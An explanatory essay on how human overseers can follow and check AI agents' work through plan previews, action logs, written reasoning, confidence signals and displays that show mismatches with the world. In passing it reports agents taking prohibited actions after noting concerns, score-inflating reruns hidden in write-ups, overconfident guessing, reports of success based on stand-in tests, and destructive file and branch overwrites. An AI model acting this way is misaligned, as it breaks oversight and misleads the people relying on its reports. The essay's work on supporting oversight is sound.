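When a plan changes, people need to see the consequences as well as the change. Klein and colleagues note that flight software can hide the later effects of a decision from the pilot making it. A good teammate would point out the effects the pilot might not anticipate. Likewise, when the overseer changes the plan by bringing a deadline forward, the agent should show which checks it will have to drop to meet it.

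It is hard to see when automation is near its limits because it often gives no sign that it is having difficulty. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can keep the aircraft level by correcting more and more strongly. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can barely correct any further, and then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft with little warning. Woods and Sarter point out that a human pilot would have mentioned the growing effort, or a colleague would have seen it. They want automation to indicate when it is having difficulty, taking extreme action or competing with another agent for control.

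An AI agent's effort can be hidden in the same way. An agent that succeeds on its thirtieth attempt can deliver a file that looks the same as one from an agent that succeeded on its first. The overseer could see the difference if the agent showed how many times it had retried, any unusual steps such as editing a test, and any files another agent was also changing. These signs show how the work is going and can supplement the agent's stated confidence, which has its own problems.

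Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that grows stronger in stages as the machine approaches its limit. A single alarm at a fixed threshold would not be enough, because designers often set the threshold too early or too late. Woods and Sarter also warn that a machine can give too much feedback, so timing matters as much as content.

### Four ways to follow an AI agent's work

An overseer can learn what a language model agent is doing from a plan preview, a progress summary, an action log or the model's written reasoning, and each would expose different mistakes.

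Suppose the overseer tells the agent to copy records slowly during office hours so that the company's website stays fast. Halfway through, the overseer changes the destination server, and the agent writes a new plan that omits the speed limit. This is the same as the altitude problem, but with a language model instead of flight software.

A plan preview is the only one of these the overseer can always read before the agent starts. But the new plan may look reasonable, and the overseer has to notice what is missing, as the pilots did. Marking every difference from the old plan would help, because "removed: office-hours speed limit" is much easier to see than a missing line.

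In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with smart locks and other everyday decisions, many people missed a broken requirement even though they were reviewing a short text. Reviewers may do better or worse with agents' plans, which are often longer but may get closer attention from the people responsible for them.

Approving each plan also takes time. Mirsky and colleagues note that asking a person to decide achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise. In their example, a personal assistant might reschedule a routine appointment on its own but ask before cancelling an important meeting.

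A progress summary such as "Copying to the new server, 40% complete" takes the least effort to read. In this example it would be true, but it would also reassure the overseer while the website slowed down. A checklist of the overseer's requirements would help both during the task and at the end, because the agent would have to report on the speed limit or leave that entry visibly blank.

An action log is the best evidence of what the agent did, provided that separate software records each action as it happens. In the example, the log would contain the time of every batch of records. An overseer could use it to calculate that the agent was copying 500 records a second at 11 in the morning, but only if they thought to check the speed. Software could calculate the speed continuously and display only departures from the overseer's requirements. The log would then support transition-oriented feedback,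 although it would not explain why the agent had dropped the limit.

Written reasoning might explain it. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The agent in the example might write, "The speed limit was for the old server, so it no longer applies." That sentence would show the overseer both the mistake and its cause.

Tests in 2026 found that an AI's written reasoning can show what it has done but doesn't always predict what it will do next. In Epoch AI's research task, someone who read the transcripts would have caught the reruns that inflated the score, which the write-ups obscured. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down concerns about prohibited actions and then went ahead with them, when an overseer reading those concerns might have expected it to stop.

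Mirsky and colleagues report that an AI's chain of thought sometimes omits factors that influenced its decision, and that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it doesn't give the real basis for it. They add that explanations do not consistently help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. A suspicious line in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

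Overseers can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. If an agent writes that it chose a slow copying method to protect a live database, the overseer can give it the same task on a database nobody is using. If the agent still chooses the slow method over several runs, the live database probably did not determine its choice. Mirsky and colleagues similarly want people to be able to challenge an AI's premises and see how the conclusion changes. Testing every decision this way would take too long, but it could be worthwhile for a kind of decision that the agent will make hundreds of times.

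### Adaptability against predictability

The more freely an agent adapts, the more its overseer has to keep track of. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily give tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but are reluctant to trust complex software agents the same way.

When an agent changes how it works, its overseer can spend more time keeping up than the change saves. Suppose an agent finishes a weekly report four minutes sooner by choosing whichever method suits that week's data, but the overseer then spends six minutes working out which method it used before they can check the result, so the team loses two minutes a week. If the agent names the method at the top of the report and the overseer needs only one minute to account for it, the team gains three minutes a week.

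Klein and colleagues describe policies as another way to reduce the conflict. A policy is a rule that limits what an agent may do. Separate software enforces it, so a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. People can set tight limits where they doubt the agent's competence and loose ones where they trust it. They can also change the limits while the agent is running, without rewriting its code.

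In the copying example, the overseer could set the speed limit on the database itself. The limit would then stay in place whenever the agent rewrote its plan, and the overseer would not have to check each new plan for it.

A policy makes only part of an agent's behaviour predictable. The agent could stay below the speed limit and still copy the wrong tables. Someone also has to think of the rule in advance, and a rule that made sense then can later get in the way. If the website is closed for maintenance, the speed limit slows the copy without protecting anyone.

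Some researchers have therefore let software adjust the limits on an agent's actions as circumstances change, without asking a person. Klein and colleagues warn that this makes the agent less predictable again, because people have to anticipate changes to the limits as well as what the agent does within them. If only the overseer can change the limits, the overseer always knows them, but the agent may sometimes have to wait for a decision.

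A related approach has the machine estimate a person's mental state, for example from physiological measurements, and adapt to it. Klein and colleagues report that Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings were generally sceptical of this. The machine's behaviour would depend partly on an estimate the person could not see, and a wrong estimate could make it act differently for no apparent reason.

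Other methods leave the agent free to adapt but take the observer into account. Mirsky and colleagues describe observer-aware planning, in which an agent choosing between actions considers how people will interpret them. Alice does something similar if she stays on the main road because a side street would make Bob think she was lost. The agent may have to choose a slightly slower method to be easier to follow.

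Mirsky and colleagues also describe model reconciliation, in which an agent compares its understanding of the task with the person's and explains the differences. In the altitude case, the agent would have sent one message about the deleted limits, since the pilot already knew about the new runway. The method can keep explanations short, but it depends on the agent correctly judging what the person believes. If the agent wrongly assumes that the person knows about a change, it will leave out the explanation they most need.

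## Signalling uncertainty so that people catch the right errors

An agent can show its plan, its assumptions and its retries and still leave the overseer with more to check than time allows. If it also indicates which parts are most likely to be wrong, the overseer can check those first. In their September 2026 puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues divide this process into four steps:

1. The AI detects that it is uncertain.
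2. The AI expresses the uncertainty.
3. The person notices it.
4. The person acts well on it, by checking the doubtful answers and leaving the sound ones alone.

A failure at any step makes the signal ineffective. Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a company's revenue last year, and the accounts contain two different figures. If the AI finds only one, it has no discrepancy to report. If it finds both but gives only one, the overseer can't tell from the answer that there is a discrepancy. If it attaches the same warning about possible errors to every answer, the overseer has probably learned to skip it. Even an overseer who reads a specific warning may pick the wrong figure if they can't tell which one the auditors approved.

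The losses multiply. If each step worked 80% of the time, the overseer would correct only 41% of the errors.

### Two measures of a confidence signal

To measure calibration, researchers group an AI's answers by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, so a perfectly calibrated AI has an ECE of zero. An AI that reports 90% confidence on every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of 0.30.

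The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

An AI that reports 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But like the invoice reader that gave every invoice the same confidence score, its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Every pair of answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. An overseer with time to check 30 answers has to choose them at random and will find nine of the 30 errors on average.

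A second AI also gets 70 right, but reports 99% confidence in each right answer and 98% in each wrong one. Its ECE is poor, at about 0.3, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. An overseer who checks the 30 answers with the lowest confidence will find every error, but one who believes the 98% figure may not check any of them. Discrimination therefore helps people choose which answers to check, while calibration helps them decide how many are worth checking.

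### What the puzzle models detected and expressed

Poelitz and colleagues applied both measures to recordings from their earlier puzzle benchmark, in which a human Helper describes pieces and an AI Worker picks them out from 24, many of them similar. They analysed 554 placements by GPT-4.1, which chose the right piece 53% of the time, and compared three ways of getting a confidence figure from it. The first was the raw probability the model assigned to the piece number as it wrote its answer. The second was the same probability after a standard correction that flattens overconfident figures. For the third, they asked the model in a separate request to give a probability for each of the 24 pieces.

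| Confidence figure | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Corrected probability | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Separate estimate | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The correction removed the overconfidence but did not help separate right placements from wrong ones. The small differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Even with the separate estimate, a wrong placement would have higher confidence than a right one in roughly one pair out of three.

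The separate estimates became appropriately more spread out as instructions became vaguer. The researchers rewrote the Helper's messages at several levels of detail, from a piece number with a full description down to "Place the next piece." Errors rose from 0% with the most detailed messages to 77% with the vaguest, while the spread of the estimates grew from about that of an even split among four pieces to about that of an even split among 16.

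The estimates barely changed when the researchers surrounded the right piece with similar ones, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. GPT-4.1 often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece, with almost as much confidence as it had placed on the right one, rather than dividing it among the similar pieces as an uncertain model might. These errors pass the first step undetected, so they need other safeguards.

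The models also expressed little of the uncertainty they did detect. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to three models, showing them the pieces as images, and counted how often each asked for clarification:

- GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions.
- GPT-5.5 asked on 6.2%.
- GPT-5 asked on 16.7%.

Almost all of these questions were specific ones about the confusing piece. Only GPT-5 clearly asked more often on the harder instructions. It asked on 22% of the instructions where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of those where the Worker had chosen the right one. When the researchers described the pieces in text instead, GPT-5 asked more often overall, but the difference between the two groups of instructions was no longer significant.

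Training on people's preferences can make models worse at asking questions, and it may be part of the reason they don't express more uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument that raters penalise expressions of uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure. If that is right, a model could get better at estimating its own errors and still not mention them.

### What 210 people did with the signals

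The second half of the study tested the human steps. The researchers recruited 210 people in the UK and gave them recorded exchanges to judge from the Helper's side. Participants saw the target pattern and the conversation up to one of the Worker's messages. They rated how likely the Worker was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

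Each participant saw one of five versions:

- Default: the Worker's original message, which often just repeated the Helper's words.
- Description: the original message plus a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- Description and aimed hedges: the same, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. The researchers chose where to add it because they knew the answers.
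- Description and self-aimed hedges: the same expression of doubt, added wherever the model's own estimates were spread out beyond a set level.
- Visible board: the original message plus a view of the Worker's board.

| Version | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 86 |
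| Description and aimed hedges | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Description and self-aimed hedges | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Visible board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the default messages, people could not tell right from wrong at all. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.50.

Half of the improvement from 78% to 36% came from the descriptions. If the Helper asks for a clockwise spiral and the Worker reports placing a counter-clockwise one, a careful reader can see the mistake even if the Worker sounds sure. Adding the aimed hedges reduced the figure by about the same amount again, though this effect only just reached statistical significance. People who had both descriptions and hedges judged placements about as well as those who could see the board. The study didn't test hedges without descriptions, so it doesn't show how much a hedge would help someone who has no description to compare with the request.

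The self-aimed hedges lowered the Worker's apparent confidence just as much, so people clearly noticed them. But the hedges barely distinguished wrong placements from right ones. On the early puzzles used for this part of the study, the model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Of the 42 placements the hedges marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements in these puzzles.

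People acted on the hedges anyway. They accepted correct placements that were hedged 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. They accepted wrong placements that the hedges missed slightly more often than with the description alone, 62% against 56%. These figures come from few placements, and none of the differences between self-aimed hedges and descriptions alone were statistically significant. The evidence that badly aimed hedges do harm is therefore only suggestive, though there is strong evidence that they are worse than well-aimed ones.

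The aimed hedges relied on an answer key, which no working AI has, so they show what an ideal signal could achieve. Even with these hedges, people would accept about 23 wrong pieces for every 27 right ones, because the Worker was right on only 36% of these placements.

Participants also judged recordings, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle and the Worker never replied. In a live task, a person who asked the Worker to check might get a correction or the same mistake again, and might stop asking after a few false alarms.

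### Pilots and icing advice

Experienced pilots used a changing confidence display well in an earlier experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

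The group given updates on the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. An overall reliability figure, like the AI that reports 70% every time, can be exactly right without giving a pilot any reason to doubt the advice more on one approach than on another.

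In an earlier icing study, Sarter and a colleague found that accurate advice improved pilots' handling of the ice, but inaccurate advice made their handling worse than it was with no aid. Inaccurate advice did the most harm when the display gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who receives a description still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that the description doesn't fit how the aircraft is flying.

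### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) got a more surprising result in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, because their hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on half of the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

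| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |

The figures are the share of questions people answered correctly. First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy over the plain AI answers, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy.

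Random hedges helped, even though they did not indicate which answers were wrong, because people could look the answers up and often find the errors themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

The AI was also weak, getting only 50% of questions right when people without it got 74%, so almost anything that made people rely on themselves was likely to help. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by three or four points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight points when the AI was wrong. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that hedging at random would reduce accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 70% of questions. Many AI systems in use today are more accurate than that on everyday questions.

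People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the version without hedges. A developer who wants people to keep using a product therefore has a reason to leave hedges out, even if hedging makes people more accurate.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people could check once they noticed the doubt. Kim and colleagues' participants could use the internet, and the pilots could see how the aircraft responded. The people judging puzzle recordings had only the conversation and the target pattern, so when a correct placement came with a hedge, they had little evidence for overruling the hedge.

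In the formula for team accuracy, this is the difference between a high and a low h, the person's success rate after rejecting an answer. A good signal doesn't help if h is low on the cases it marks. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which people accepted more of the AI's advice when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. But their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

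The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues scored final answers to yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer has the right one. Poelitz and colleagues counted whether people would accept a placement, and someone who rejects a wrong piece still doesn't know which of the other 23 is right. A hedge can therefore improve scores on yes-or-no questions but still leave people with much of the work when they have to find the right piece.

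A few hedges may also make people more careful when the AI does not hedge. Kim and colleagues' first-person group answered 44% of questions correctly when the AI was wrong and had not hedged, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. In the puzzle study, people accepted 37% of wrong placements that had no hedge after the aimed hedges were introduced, down from 51%. Neither comparison was a main test in its study, so the effect needs a direct experiment.

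The effect of hedging would probably fade if people found that the hedges had little to do with accuracy. Poelitz and colleagues note that in a 2022 experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

People also interpret the same hedge differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it had been unable to answer, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer doesn't take it as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

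### How often current models guess

An AI can keep doubtful answers from the overseer by declining to give them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

According to Artificial Analysis (2025), most earlier tests encouraged models to guess. They rewarded right answers and didn't penalise wrong ones, which gave models, and the companies training them, a reason to attempt every question. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raised the expected score. AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely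 to give a wrong answer than a right one to its difficult questions.

The best models have improved a great deal since then, but they still differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions most models could answer, includes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or none, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

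Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. But Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of right answers in November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model that answers more questions correctly can still leave its overseer with more wrong answers to catch. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% wrongly and gave no full answer to 10%, so it guessed on roughly 70% of the questions it could not answer correctly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to 37%.

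An overseer who accepted every answer would therefore be wrong about a quarter of the time with Fable 5.1 and one time in 14 with Carbon. But Carbon would leave them with nearly four times as many questions to research. If they could answer more than about a third of those questions themselves, they would end up with more right answers by using Carbon, as well as far fewer wrong ones. If they had no time to research any, they would get more right answers from Fable 5.1 but would have to decide whether these were worth the extra errors.

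Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Those figures come from the older version of the test, so they aren't comparable with the October rates.

The rate also combines failures at the first two steps. A model that gives an unreliable answer instead of declining may have failed to detect that the answer was unreliable, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Better training on when to decline would fix the second fault, but fixing the first requires a better estimate of how reliable the model's answers are.

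### Confidence in long tasks

Confidence in a single answer is a poor guide to whether an agent will finish a long task. Even if an agent is rightly 95% confident in each step, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent steps without an error.

Agents in recent tests were far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap in long tasks. Halfway through, agents reported an average confidence of 77%, but they went on to succeed 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65% and their expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34, which is still poor.

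An early warning would be the most useful, because the overseer could redirect the agent before it wasted hours or did damage. But *Last Step Matters* found that confidence early in a task predicted failure poorly, so overseers should probably give little weight to high confidence reported halfway through.

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, even though the agents had more information by then. The difference was not always significant. One possible explanation is that an agent reviewing its own work finds the same reasoning convincing a second time. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration. An overseer can do the same by asking "What is wrong with this?" instead of "Is this right?"

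Another approach estimates confidence from what the agent did. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built a simple statistical model that uses features of an agent's entire run, from its overall course to the stability of individual steps. On eight benchmarks, its estimates were better calibrated than those of strong existing methods and better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Because the method needs the whole run, it is better suited to deciding which finished jobs to check than to stopping one that is going wrong.

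Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately by rewarding confidence estimates that are close to the truth. But *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind trained models to estimate their confidence in single answers, not whether an agent would complete a long task.

### Numbers, words, ranges and abstention

Once an AI has a useful estimate of its uncertainty, numbers are the most practical way to present it to an overseer with many answers to review, because software can sort them and apply a threshold. Numbers also make errors in the estimates easy to measure. An AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, whereas nobody can say exactly how often "probably" should be right. But Kim and colleagues point out that even experts often misread numerical probabilities and error bars.

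People tend to find words more natural, though small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
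| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A model that alternated between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" for variety would change people's reliance by 40 points without any change in the evidence. A developer could avoid this by allowing only a few phrases and tying each to a measured level of accuracy. One example in Microsoft's design guidance, "I am 60% confident that", combines words with a number. In the same guidance, Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

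A range suits a quantity such as a price or a delivery date, where an answer can be nearly right. Kim and colleagues describe a study of house valuation by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which people saw the AI's uncertainty as a plot of dots spread over the possible values. The display made them slow down and think more analytically. But a range can be accurate and useless, just as the AI that always reports 70% can be. A valuation between £10,000 and £10 million will almost always contain the true price, so the overseer should look at how narrow the ranges are as well as how often they contain the true value.

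Abstention is the only one of these formats that gives people no answer to copy. The participants who judged medical questions without AI did better than every group that had its help, because they could not adopt its mistakes. But an AI that declines too often creates more work, and a bare refusal leaves out anything useful it found. In the revenue example, the AI could decline to choose, give both figures with the page each came from, and ask which one the auditors approved. The overseer might then settle the question in a minute instead of spending an hour starting again.

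## Helping people catch errors the AI does not know it is making

When an AI has no sign that it is wrong, as when GPT-4.1 confidently chose the wrong puzzle pieces, an overseer cannot use its confidence scores or hedges to catch the error. The overseer needs information that does not depend on the AI's own doubts.

### The right action in the wrong world

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight software's actions would have been right if its model of the world had been accurate. Dekker and Woods (2024) argue in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* that such errors are most dangerous when the machine has the authority to act by itself ("strong") and gives people little feedback ("silent").

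In July 2025, a product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, to reorganise some files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, he reported that the assistant's command to create a folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move the files there, which would have been right if the folder had existed, but its attempts overwrote all but one of them.

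A machine can check parts of its model. For example, the assistant could have confirmed that the folder existed before moving anything. But every check relies on further assumptions, such as that the machine is looking in the right place and that the result is current, and it can't check all of them at once.

The AI may also check the wrong thing. In about three quarters of the failures that *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined, the agent either skipped the check that mattered to the user or tested a stand-in, such as a helper function. A passing test on a stand-in gives the agent more reason to report success, even though it adds no evidence that the user's problem is solved.

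Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. Unverified assumptions about the task or its environment caused 31% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to add the work to the project.

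Agents often have evidence of their errors but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. A person might have done so if a display had made the evidence easy to see.

### The Ohio State design rule

The Ohio State laboratory behind the nurse study is developing design principles for machines that work with people. According to the university, the first principle on the laboratory's preliminary list is that a machine should convey how it is misaligned with the world, even when it is unaware of the misalignment. The laboratory uses "misaligned" to mean mismatched with the situation, whereas AI safety researchers usually use it for an AI whose goals differ from what people intend. An AI with the right goals can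 still be misaligned in the laboratory's sense.

A machine can't report a mismatch it has no sign of, so *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) leaves the comparison to the person. The display shows both the current state of the world and the machine's interpretation of it, so that the person can see where they differ.

In one example from this research, mud on a self-driving car's sensors makes the car treat a clear road as full of obstacles. A passenger who sees only "Braking" on the screen has nothing to check against the road, but if the screen marks an obstacle ten metres ahead, the passenger can look up and see that the road is empty.

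The 737 MAX had an alert that could have done something similar. It was meant to warn pilots when the sensor feeding the flight software disagreed with the one on the other side of the aircraft, so it could have exposed the false reading without the software having to detect it. But Dekker and Woods report that the alert did not work on 80% of the fleet. Even a working alert might not have been enough in the first crash, because the pilots had never heard of the software and could not have known how it was responding to the false reading.

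Jalaeian and colleagues drew this rule and 13 others from 120 articles, then revised them after 21 practitioners, in two groups, had used them to evaluate technologies. They say the rules still need empirical testing. The nurse study is a reason for caution, because its participants followed misleading predictions even with the patient's data on the same screen. Another of the laboratory's rules, to make a display no more assertive than necessary, may help explain this. The reason for that rule is that a wrong recommendation does more harm when it is forceful. On the laboratory's scale, highlighting data is less assertive than recommending a conclusion.

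### Five ways to show a mismatch

A display can show the AI's interpretation of a situation next to evidence from the world. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a web agent that acted as if it had reached Mark Johnson's profile when a slow-loading page still showed another user's. The label "Editing: Mark Johnson" above a live image of the page would expose the mistake. The two have to be close together. *HANSEL* (2026) notes that when an agent's sources and action record appear separately, users have to work out how they are connected. A side-by-side display misses errors in the evidence itself, such as an image that is a minute old.

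When an AI precisely describes the object or action it chose, people can see if it chose the wrong one, as they did in the puzzle study. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes deleted the wrong file because they had not checked which other files depended on it. Precise descriptions would also help here, because a knowledgeable reader might spot the mistake from the file's name but not from "Removed one unused file". But a description based on the agent's false belief will repeat the error. Gemini CLI, for example, could have reported the exact name of a folder that did not exist. Separate software should therefore take the description from the actual file or folder.

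Stating assumptions helps most when someone can check them. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose memory wrongly records that a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code project, is unprotected. The agent then forces through a change that overwrites the branch's history. If the display had shown "Assumes the branch is unprotected (recorded Monday)", the overseer or a piece of software could have checked the current setting. The display would still omit any assumptions the agent had not identified.

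Writing down its interpretation doesn't seem to help an agent correct itself. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had agents state their understanding of a software bug and their planned fix before editing any code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. No person reviewed the statements before the agents went ahead, so the experiment doesn't show whether an overseer would have caught the misreadings.

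A display can also show which inputs are missing or unusual. Jalaeian and colleagues want people to see which data they and the machine both have, which only one of them has, and which neither has. In their example, a smart irrigation system overwaters during a rainy season. A note saying "No weather data for 12 days" would tell the gardener why the sprinklers were on in the rain. This method misses wrong inputs that look normal. Almost every decision also lacks some information, so the list of gaps could get long, and people would learn to ignore it.

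An independent check can expose an error that the AI has no sign of. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that a verifier with the same information as the original agent adds little. In the paper's own cases, verifiers approved work without checking where a claimed fact came from, what state the environment was in, or whether the agent had done the task the user asked for. Independent judges and fresh checks of the environment could catch most of the errors.

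Running the same model again is a poor way to catch its errors. Mehta had four models attempt each of 50 bug-fixing tasks five times. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a failed fix all five times. Its wrong fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs, so an overseer who took agreement between runs as confirmation would have accepted many of them.

Using a different model helps only partly. The reported overlap implies that Llama 4 also failed every time on about 17 of those 19 tasks, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed in every run. But on 16 tasks, only one of the four models failed in this confident, consistent way, so comparing models could have given people a reason to doubt its answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may share fewer mistakes or more.

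### An edit to the wrong file

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to raise the price of a kettle in an online shop from £40 to £45. The server holds the price list that the website reads and a backup copy. The agent edits the backup, rereads the file to confirm the new price, and reports that the update is complete, but customers still pay £40.

| What the overseer sees | Does it reveal the mistake? |
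|---|---|
| "99% confident" | No |
| "Kettle: £40 changed to £45" | No, because both copies had the same old price |
| "I read the file again and the new price is there" | No, because this is true of the backup |
| "Edited backup/prices.csv" | Yes, if the overseer knows that the website uses another file |
| "Assumes that the website reads this file" | Only if someone checks |
| "Live shop page not checked" | No, but it shows where to look |
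| "Price in file: £45. Price on shop page: £40" | Yes, even to someone who knows nothing about the files |
| "A second agent approved the change" | Not if it saw only the same file, but probably if it started from the shop page |

The comparison with the shop page works best because the overseer cares about what customers pay. It would also catch other faults with the same result, such as a failed upload, even if nobody had predicted them. But if the website updates its prices once an hour, a correct edit would look wrong until the next update, so the display should also show when the page last updated.

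The overseer then has to correct the agent's belief as well as the price. If they say only "It's still £40", the agent may edit the backup again. "The website reads the other file" would be a better correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes agents that got stuck in loops and made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

### When explanations help people check

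An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without exposing the error. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Each person could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had selected, or an AI's explanation.

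| Support | Average time | Answers accepted | Correct judgments | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the acceptance and accuracy figures. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because people with explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers, which made up for the errors they missed. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy might choose the explanations, even though people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors.

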